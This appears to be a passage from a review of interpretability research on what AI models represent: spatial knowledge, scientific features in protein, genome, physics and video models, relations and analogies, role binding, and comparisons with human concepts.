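In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models encode latitude, longitude and time, and that a map of places can be recovered from their activations. Anyone can check whether a latitude is correct. But a model could store the coordinates of two towns without being able to work out which is further east.

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters on direction, distance and borders among 506 electoral wards in England. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 48.7% when credit also required answering the opposite question correctly. The researchers then tested abstraction, composition and grounding separately.

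*Abstraction* here means treating north and east as the same type of thing. A linear probe sorted questions into seven types: direction, distance, topology (borders and containment) and their combinations. In Llama and the four Qwen models, it was over 99.9% accurate on a random test set. It was still 80–83% accurate when trained on words such as "north" and "close" and tested on questions with "east" and "far". In the three Mistral models, it was 53–58% accurate on the random test set and 22–29% accurate on the questions with new words.

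The probe results are mostly evidence about vocabulary, because the questions followed templates and a phrase like "north of" reveals the type. A probe on the smallest Qwen model's activations was 99.95% accurate, but the model answered only 50% of yes/no questions correctly, and it got both a question and its opposite right less than 1% of the time.

For *composition*, the researchers used questions such as whether one ward is west of another and also borders it. They trained a probe to predict the right answer, then compared its score for the combined question with the sum of its scores for the simple ones. On yes/no questions, the correlation was 0.98–0.99 in Llama and Qwen and 0.33–0.53 in Mistral. But the combined and simple questions share place names and most of their wording, which could produce some of this correlation.

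The *grounding* test put the wards' coordinates, distance and bearing in the prompt and, because "close" is vague, defined it as up to about 48 km apart. When the prompt gave no limit, Llama's yes/no answers implied one of about 17 km, and grading it by that limit raised its accuracy on distance from 62% to 70%. With all the information in the prompt, a distance question only requires comparing two numbers, but accuracy on yes/no questions stayed near 50%. These models are much better at recognising the language of distance than at connecting it with kilometres. Larger models could presumably make this comparison easily.

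A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read one such string, the Jacobian lens showed the protein's biological function at intermediate layers. The input's vocabulary doesn't easily explain this result, since the letters contain no biological terms, but Claude may have seen the same sequence in training next to the protein's name. A newly discovered protein with no close relatives would make a better test.

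### Protein features and database labels

Protein language models train on these strings of letters alone, usually by filling in hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, one such model. They compared the SAE features with Swiss-Prot, a database that records where proteins have binding sites, domains (distinct parts, often with their own function) and other structures.

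Scoring the matches was tricky because a feature may mark only a small part of a domain. One feature was active on just two amino acids in each domain of a certain type. It was never wrong, but it covered only 1.1% of the amino acids with that label. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with a correct activation}}{\text{all domains}}$$

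This feature would score about 0.02 with ordinary recall, but it scores 1 with recall per domain. A feature counted as a match only if it scored above 0.5 on both the proteins used to select it and a separate set.

Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched a label, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. For neurons, the maximums were 46 matches and 15 concepts. The SAE has 10,240 features for every 320 neurons, so the raw match counts overstate its advantage. About 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of concepts covered is more informative, although the SAE also had more candidates for each concept.

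Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of its features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds tracked individual amino acids. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. Larger models match more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a version with 3 billion parameters matched 49% of 476 concepts, compared with 15–20% for the smallest version.

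Sometimes the database was incomplete. One feature, which marks a short pattern called a Nudix box, was strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box, but another database, InterPro, did list one. This is a useful check, but InterPro also relies heavily on sequence similarity, so a laboratory measurement would be more independent.

Automatic labels are easier to produce, but they can be wrong, as GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons can be. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of a newer protein model, including 1,189 related to catalysis.

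Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features were active on glycines in such repeats. Amplifying them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine at a hidden position three places later. Amplifying features that respond to glycine in general had an effect only at the position where they were amplified. ESM-2 evidently uses the spacing, but it could do so without representing the reason for it, which is that only glycine is small enough to fit in the centre of collagen's triple helix.

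### A virus feature in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers found an SAE feature that is active on *prophages*, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The feature is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. It still responded when the developers scrambled the spacers' letters, which suggests that it partly tracks where viral DNA usually occurs.

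*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool.

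The feature generalises, but a few well-chosen genomes could make it look much more reliable than it is. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) similarly calls its own Evo 2 features only candidate associations, because the researchers used the same data to select and display them.

The reference labels were incomplete here too. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unlabeled regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely viral DNA. Many others seemed to be different kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages and may explain many of the false alarms.

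### Vortices in a physics model

Walrus is a transformer trained on numerical simulations of fluids and other physical systems to predict how each system will change next. It is given no text, so its features can't represent vocabulary. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for a vortex direction in shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on flows with vortices and on smooth flows.

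Subtracting this direction removed vortices from a simulation. This could have happened without any concept of a vortex, because Walrus predicts changes between steps, so suppressing all changes would preserve the smooth starting state. Adding the direction to a smooth flow was therefore a better test, and it produced well-formed vortices. Similar directions made fluids mix more or less, or a simulation run faster or slower.

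The researchers then averaged the vortex direction over all positions, which removes information about layout, and added it to other systems. In a simulated gas, the direction produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where physicists would expect vortices. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where nothing flows, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation. A direction that represents spiral shapes rather than rotation would explain the chemical result equally well. Such a direction would be closer to a style than to a physical process.

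Fear and colleagues judged these effects from pictures, and they ask whether Walrus simulates a real vortex or just makes the output look like one. The evidence from the pressure is mixed. The pressure pattern should flatten when a vortex disappears, but it flipped when they subtracted the full direction, though not when they subtracted the averaged one. Forcing a vortex into a flow that was far from forming one required strong steering, which badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

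Physics offers a more precise check. The fluid in these shear flows can't be compressed, so its velocity $(u_x, u_y)$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial u_x}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial u_y}{\partial y} = 0$$

at every point. If steering makes the error in this equation much larger, the vortex is at least partly cosmetic. Researchers could also pass a steered frame to a conventional simulator and see whether the vortex develops as Walrus predicts.

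### Rolling balls in video models

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied the video generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling, colliding and flying balls, so they knew every speed and the strength of gravity exactly. They added noise to the videos, ran them through the models, and trained linear probes on the activations. They scored the probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

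Gravity is especially informative because no single picture shows it. A probe on one time step of the noise-free compressed video scored only 0.07–0.12. A probe on the activations for the same time step scored 0.41–0.81, so the models had combined information from different moments. They stored most of this information near the ball. Probes on this region, which covered 1–2% of the tokens, did better than probes on all the tokens.

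The researchers also tested the probes on new scenes, for example with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, or another camera angle. They used ten videos of each new scene to adjust the scale and offset of the predictions but kept each probe's direction. The median score was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, which had scored 0.84 on the original scenes.

Activations for frames before a collision also contained information about a ball's speed after it. This isn't good evidence that the models predict the speed, because their attention covers the whole clip and the noisy input included the frames after the collision.

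To test whether the models use this information, Kneifl and colleagues steered the direction in which a ball rolls. They started from random noise that normally produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards "right". In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than asking for a rightward roll in the prompt. Prompting worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in under 5% for the others. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball. The models therefore use the direction of motion when they generate a video. However, a model could set the direction without knowing any physics, and the researchers could not steer other properties, such as gravity.

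### From a matching category to a mechanism

A feature can match a scientific category because the model has learned something that usually accompanies it. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives an example from protein models, where up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this doesn't prove the models rely on structure for their predictions. Amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution, so a model could learn these pairs from the sequences without representing the fold.

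Protein features have a similar problem. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, reports that most of the model's labelled features detect a protein family or domain, and calls the labels "descriptions and not causal tests". Proteins in the same family usually have the same function, so in most data a feature that detects the family will also seem to detect the function.

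A small mutation could help show whether a feature represents a protein family or whether the protein works. One of Simon and Zou's features activates on a family of enzymes that cut other proteins. These enzymes need a particular serine to cut, and replacing it with the amino acid alanine nearly stops them from working while leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged. If the feature stays fully active after this mutation, it represents the family. If its activation falls sharply for this mutation but not for harmless ones nearby, it may represent whether the enzyme works. That result would show at most that the model represents whether the enzyme works, not that it represents how the enzyme cuts.

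The test for a mechanism is easier to describe for a thrown ball. Without air resistance, a ball that leaves level ground at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ lands after

$$T = \frac{2v\sin\theta}{g}$$

seconds, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. If $v\sin\theta$ is 5 metres per second and $g$ is 10 metres per second squared, the flight lasts one second. Suppose researchers found a way to steer gravity in a video model. Doubling the internal value should halve the flight time, and doubling the upward speed as well should restore it to one second. A model that had learned only that stronger gravity goes with faster falls might make the ball land sooner, but it would probably get the times wrong, particularly for combinations of speed and gravity that were absent from its training videos.

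## Relations and analogies

A relation involves two or more things, such as a dog chasing a cat or Paris being the capital of France, while a property like toxicity or speed describes one thing, such as a comment or a ball. The order of the things in a relation usually matters, since "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" describe different events.

A separate feature for each item can't distinguish "the actor sees the chef" from "the chef sees the actor", because adding up one vector per item gives both sentences the same total. Keeping track of which item fills which role is the *binding problem*. It also arises for "a red cube and a blue ball", because the list red, blue, cube, ball doesn't show which object is red.

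A model could get around this with one feature for "dog as chaser" and another for "dog as chased". But with 5,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, it would need 10 million such features, and it might have none for "llama as chaser" if no llama chased anything in its training text. It would need fewer features if it could combine any item with any role, as tensor products of fillers and roles do.

A model also has to represent the relation itself, so that "capital of" works for both France and Japan. Researchers have proposed that the model adds a fixed vector to the country's representation, multiplies that representation by a matrix, or uses a vector that triggers a computation in later layers.

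### Vector offsets

In 2013, researchers reported that word vectors could solve analogies by arithmetic:

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

If the offset from the vector for "man" to the vector for "king" is the same as the offset from "woman" to "queen", that offset can represent the relation. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives this pattern from word statistics. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen" to the extent that "man" and "queen" together predict the same surrounding words as "king" and "woman" together. Statistical dependence between the words in each pair adds some further error.

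The usual test of such analogies is easier to pass than it looks. If "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "king". The test normally excludes the three input words as answers, so the word it selects may simply be the nearest neighbour of "king". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) therefore proposed comparing the scores with baselines that don't use the offset. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) notes that excluding the input words improves scores drastically.

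Offsets can also look consistent when the pairing is wrong. If countries lie in one region and capitals in another, the offset from France to Tokyo may point in nearly the same direction as the offset from France to Paris. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that this may explain part of the success of word vectors, but that several standard sets also had offsets specific to the correct pairs.

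Zhang and McCoy found much cleaner offsets in small networks that store strings of digits. For example,

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle \approx \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle$$

The second and third strings differ only in the middle digit. If each string's vector is a sum of vectors that each represent a digit in its position, subtracting one string's vector from the other cancels the digits they share and leaves "replace 1 with 5 in second place". The nearest vector was the correct one 99.2% of the time, even though the input strings were allowed as answers.

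A fixed offset can't represent every relation, however. Turning "hot" into its opposite requires the offset cold minus hot, while turning "cold" into its opposite requires hot minus cold. These offsets are equal only if both are zero, which would mean that "hot" and "cold" have the same vector.

### Linear maps

A more flexible proposal is that a relation is a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$, which together turn the vector for a subject $s$ into the vector for an object $o$:

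$$o = W s + b$$

Suppose $W$ swaps the two coordinates and $b = (1, 0)$. France, at $(2,3)$, becomes $(3,2) + (1,0) = (4,2)$, which is Paris. Japan, at $(1,5)$, becomes $(5,1) + (1,0) = (6,1)$, which is Tokyo. No single offset would work for both, because the step from France to Paris is $(2,-1)$, and adding it to Japan gives $(3,4)$ instead of $(6,1)$.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for such maps in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, 2023). They took $s$ from the subject's last token at an intermediate layer and $o$ from the final layer, just before the model predicts the next word. For each relation, they calculated how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ and averaged the result over eight examples to get $W$. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of average, but over general text instead of examples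 of one relation.

The 47 relations included the instrument a musician plays and the usual colour of a fruit. The test used only new subjects for which GPT-J gave the right answer. For almost half of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as GPT-J more than 60% of the time. An offset alone did worse. The map worked poorly for some relations, such as a company's CEO. Since GPT-J got those test cases right too, it must retrieve those facts in a way that one linear map doesn't capture.

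The map can also be used to work out how to edit a subject's vector. For the map to give Tokyo as France's capital, its output has to change by $(6,1) - (4,2) = (2,-1)$. Undoing the swap gives $(-1,2)$, and adding this to France gives $(1,5)$, the vector for Japan. Hernandez and colleagues used the same calculation to look for a change to Miles Davis's vector that would make GPT-J output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument, and found that such edits can control the model's answers.

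In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used linear maps to study hierarchies. They examined the relation between an item and its parent, as in "Tokyo is part of Japan", rather than the angles between categories. They fitted separate maps for different levels of five hierarchies: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted the location maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

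In Llama 3.1 8B, directions derived from the maps identified the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a linear classifier. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers edited its vectors. An edit might subtract "part of France" from the vector for Paris and add "part of Germany", and it succeeded if Germany became more likely than France to come next. These edits worked 56% of the time, while random changes of the same size almost never did.

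Directions that decoded the hierarchy well did not always control the model's answers well. For organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified 80% of parents but changed only 12% of answers. Changing an item's immediate parent sometimes had the right effect further up the hierarchy, but how well this worked depended on the model and the hierarchy. For example, moving Tokyo to France should also move it to Europe, whereas moving it to China should leave it in Asia.

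### Function vectors

A language model can often pick up a relation from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that carries the task from the examples to the new word. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any relation. Then, for each attention head, they replaced its output with its average output from the correct examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

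In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks. The *function vector* for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on that task. Adding the vector to a prompt with a single word and no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only words for which the models had answered correctly when given ten examples.

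The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the "opposite" vector and 55.2% of the time with it. A fixed offset between words couldn't do this, so the function vector probably triggers a computation in later layers. Consistent with this, it had much less effect when the researchers added it near the end of the network.

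### Whether "opposite" survives a change of format

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found that Llama 3.1's function vector for a multiple-choice question about opposites was more similar to one for a multiple-choice question about categories than to one for an open-ended question about opposites. This suggests that these function vectors don't represent "opposite" in general.

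They then searched for heads that respond to the relation regardless of format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar than other pairs. They added up the outputs of the three best heads to get a *concept vector*. Its average similarity was about 0.8 between two languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same relation.

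*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven relations and four models. The attention heads behind the two vectors were mostly different. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two vectors shared none of their top 20 heads and only six of their top 100.

To test the vectors' effects, the researchers gave the models prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving opposites and translating into French, and steered them towards giving opposites. The table shows the token whose probability rose most after "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, and the rise in percentage points.

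| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Function vectors therefore carry the format of the answer along with the relation. They usually had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent across formats. Concept vectors have little effect without supporting context in the prompt, so the representation that generalises best is apparently not the main cause of the model's performance on the task. In the 2025 study, when the prompt had no examples, the function vector made Llama 3.1 70B give a word's opposite 58% of the time, and the concept vector did so only 2% of the time.

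The search found no head that consistently represented "previous" or "next". None scored above 0.16 for these relations, while the best head scored 0.75 for opposites, categories and translation. The 70B model could still name the previous or next day, letter or number 98% of the time, and could find an item before or after a marker 62% of the time. It may have memorised the familiar sequences and used another method for the marker task.

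Letter puzzles support this explanation. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". The model solved 35% of these puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10% with the most lightly shuffled one and none with the two most heavily shuffled ones. Each alphabet had only 20 puzzles, and the method could have missed a nonlinear representation of "next". Still, a model with a general concept of "next" should have solved more of the shuffled puzzles, because the prompt included the shuffled alphabet.

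### Rules that reverse

Sometimes a model has to detect that a relation has changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a game, given to people and models, in which each made-up word, such as "baf" or "teq", has a correct response of left or right. All the correct responses then reverse without warning. A player who has learned that there are two opposite rules can switch after a single mistake, while one who has only memorised the response to each word has to relearn them all.

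People made this switch in a larger share of sessions than the models did, and larger open models did so more often than smaller ones. In successful sessions, the models' accuracy on the trial after the mistake jumped to about 80%, compared with over 90% for people. The researchers used accuracy on that same trial to decide which sessions counted as successes, which makes the jump less impressive.

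The activations provide better evidence of whether a model represents the rule separately from the words. If it does, the offset from "baf under the old rule" to "baf under the new rule" should match the offset for "teq". A classifier trained on one pair of words to distinguish the rules was 85% accurate on other words in successful sessions and 75% accurate in the rest. The offsets were also more parallel in successful sessions. The words themselves were equally easy to read from the activations in both kinds of session.

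Zeng and Wang then trained open models to make these offsets more parallel, without training them to predict the text of the game. The share of successful sessions rose from 16% to 43%. Aligning the offsets only in the lower layers had little effect on accuracy, and the higher layers gave the largest gain. This suggests that parallel offsets help the models switch rules. However, they had to use the hidden rule to decide which offsets to align, so the training may also have taught the models to detect the rule. As a control, they could train models to separate the two rules without making the offsets parallel.

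### Roles and fillers in GPT-OSS

None of this explains how a model keeps track of who chased whom in a particular sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bind fillers to roles. Its method, DISCOVER, fits an equation describing such bindings to a model's activations, replaces the activations with the equation's output, and checks whether the model still gives the right answer.

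The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. At every layer, the researchers replaced the activations for nearly all of the text that varied between questions. With the best version of the equation, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. In this version, each token's activation contained that token and all earlier ones, each bound to a role such as "subject noun" or "second letter of list x". A version without roles did worse on every task.

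The researchers supplied the roles, and therefore the correct analysis of each sentence, so the equation may have done some of the analysis for GPT-OSS. In another experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activation at the final full stop. The network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real activations, but 96% from the equation's cleaner version. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses symbolic structure imperfectly. The gap also means that success with the replacements can overstate how well the original activations represent a sentence.

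Edits to the model's own activations are more convincing. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added "polite" as an adjective of the subject:

$$h \leftarrow h - W\big(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adj.}}\big) + W\big(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adj.}}\big)$$

Here $W$ is the equation's linear transformation. GPT-OSS then answered as if the economists were polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 96% for relative clauses, such as "who recommended the astronauts". The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90%. Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change that word, but moving a word to a new role also required edits at other tokens.

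The researchers also checked whether the model might have a separate feature for every combination, like "dog as chaser". They left certain combinations out when fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on those. If the model stored each combination separately, the equation would place the left-out items no better than chance. With three items and three empty places, there are $3! = 6$ arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. It did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

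This is good evidence that GPT-OSS combines items and roles systematically, at least in short inputs built from templates. The study doesn't explain how the network computes the bindings, and several related ways of combining vectors would fit the equation equally well.

### Order of mention

Text often contains several facts of the same form, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." To answer "What does Bob eat?", a model could find the right fact by Bob's name or by its position as the second fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports that models use the order of the facts as an intermediate step.

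Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. The resulting vector could steer the model on new lists. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector when the model is asked about Petra should make it answer "amaranth".

On lists of four facts, vectors like this one changed the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. The method also worked in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences mixed in, but only 14% of the time in Llama.

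The vectors could have been encoding the order of the names instead. Zhou tested this with lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In 96–99% of cases, the activation for a question about such a person was closer to the pattern for the fact's position in the list than to the pattern for the name's position.

Zhou concludes that models represent the fact a question asks about by the fact's order and "not by the name the question contains", but this is true only of certain layers. Earlier layers represent the name, which the model needs to find the right fact, and later layers represent the answer. Order alone also can't solve the binding problem for a fact like "Alice loves Bob", where the activation reflected both which fact the question was about and whether it asked for the lover or the loved one.

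The patterns for later facts are closer together, and steering towards the middle of a list works less well than steering towards the first fact. Zhou suggests that this may help explain why models often have trouble retrieving information from the middle of long texts.

### Binding in pictures

An image generator given the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball" has to solve two binding problems, giving each object the right colour and putting the cube on top. The experiment by Spingarn and colleagues suggests that the text encoder doesn't need to bind "red" to "cube" in advance.

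However, the averaged word vectors in that experiment came from the same positions in other sentences, so they could still indicate each word's position in the prompt. The generators may have used this to match each colour to the object named just after it. Researchers could test this by giving "red" the vector it has at the position of "blue", and giving "blue" the vector it has at the position of "red". If the generators rely on position, the two objects should swap colours.

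Spatial relations need a different test, because a generator can often get them right by drawing the usual arrangement. It could draw "an astronaut riding a horse" correctly without representing who rides whom, because people usually ride horses. Researchers should therefore test each prompt together with its reverse. They could then try an edit like the one for the polite economists, swapping the roles of astronaut and horse inside the generator without changing the prompt. If the horse then appeared on the astronaut's back, and the same edit worked for a cube and a ball, that would be strong evidence that the generator represents the relation.

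## How model concepts compare with human concepts

A language model could have a feature that responds to grief in every language and wording, yet connect grief mainly with funerals and condolence cards, while a bereaved person thinks first of how it feels. Whether that model has the concept of grief depends on what having a concept requires. The argument that models have human concepts needs four premises:

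1. Models sort cases much as people do.
2. An internal state carries this sorting.
3. The same state drives many kinds of behaviour.
4. The content of that state is the content of the human concept.

Beckmann and Queloz make a weaker claim. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". On their account, a model has conceptual understanding when a feature connects the many forms in which a thing appears, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model uses that feature to produce better outputs. This roughly requires the first three premises but not the fourth, because they claim only that the model's understanding is analogous to ours.

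### Sorting things into categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people categorize 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair". The items and their 34 human categories came from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The researchers grouped each model's word vectors with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points in the same cluster, and gave it only the number of categories. At the models' best layers, the clusters scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

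This is decent agreement, but it doesn't require a large or recent model. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and fixed word vectors that predate the transformer did about as well as models with billions of parameters. Models could sort familiar things this well using little more than which words tend to occur together.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. This test is narrow because it mainly used vectors from before the first layer, and a model might still rank the birds correctly if asked. But the layers that separated the categories best matched the human ratings even less closely.

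The researchers attribute the difference to compression. They score a way of dividing items $X$ into clusters $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is an item's vector, $\bar e_c$ is its cluster's average, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. Dividing eight animals into two groups of four gives 1 bit, and dividing them into four pairs gives 2. The second term measures the detail lost by treating every item as its cluster's average, which is usually less for the pairs. A low total means efficient compression.

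The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the clusters, though, because k-means is designed to make the second term small, whereas the human categories weren't chosen to be compact in a language model's vector space. The clusters would probably have scored better even if the vectors had reproduced human similarity judgements exactly. The result shows that "furniture" and "bird" aren't the tightest possible groups of vectors, but it doesn't establish that people and models compress differently.

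### Concepts from descriptions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) provides the best evidence for the second premise. The researchers gave models descriptions of concepts rather than single words, because a word like "bat" can stand for two concepts. Each prompt for Llama 3 70B listed some descriptions with their matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word. The researchers took the model's activations for the new description as its representation of the concept. On objects from THINGS, a database of object concepts, the model named 80% correctly with one example in the prompt and 89% with 24.

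One experiment tested whether the model was just looking up descriptions in a memorised table. The examples in the prompt included the same description the model was then asked to name, paired with a wrong label such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As correct examples of other objects were added, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The other concepts in the prompt therefore affected how the model interpreted this one.

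They then measured how similar each object's representation was to every other object's, and compared these similarity patterns between prompts. The pattern from a prompt with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern from a prompt with 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation rose to 0.97. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* argues that human behaviour in many tasks rests on a common conceptual core, whereas word meanings in a transformer depend on the surrounding text. The high correlations answer this argument only partly, because all the prompts had the same format. The function vectors for "opposite" changed a lot between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the similarity patterns could also change with the format.

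The representations also predicted several kinds of human judgement:

| Human judgement | Llama 3 70B | Fixed word vectors (FastText) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 91% | 78% |
| Odd one out of three pictured objects (accuracy) | 52% | 43% |

For the 91% result, the researchers supplied the categories and the method only had to assign objects to them, so the result is not directly comparable with the 0.55 from clustering. Across 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

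In the odd-one-out task, guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and no method could exceed about 68% because people disagree with each other. The model's representations got a little over half of the way from 33% to 68%. They did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

Ningyu Xu and colleagues also used the representations to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions were best in visual areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. These predictions are weaker evidence of human-like organisation than the similarity results, because the researchers fitted a separate linear formula for each small region of the brain. Such a formula can predict activity from shared information even if the brain and the model arrange that information differently.

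### One state or many mechanisms

Steering experiments support the third premise. Adding the bridge feature changed Claude's answers about food and its descriptions of itself, and adding emotion vectors changed a model's preferences and behavior. But Ningyu Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use the representations identified in their study when writing ordinary text.

A more general difficulty is that models often use several mechanisms at once for a single task. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. Together they produce the right answer.

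Parallel mechanisms can also conflict. One language model has a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can outweigh it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that concludes some apples are institutions than one that concludes all apples are fruits.

Many philosophers hold that deep understanding means explaining a lot with a few simple principles, and a collection of shortcuts doesn't do that. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, and a model has no such limit. Networks can also find a single principle when training rewards simplicity. Beckmann and Queloz cite a small network that learned addition in which totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method that amounts to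 turning a point around a circle.

The reply is persuasive about understanding in general, but less so about the third premise. If a model uses separate mechanisms to classify whales, describe how they breathe and advise whale-watchers, no single state performs all the functions of the concept. Researchers could test this by editing the state that makes a model classify a whale as a mammal. If the model then classifies the whale as a fish but still generates text saying that it comes up for air, the edited state was only one part of what the model has in place of a concept.

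### Meaning through relations or experience

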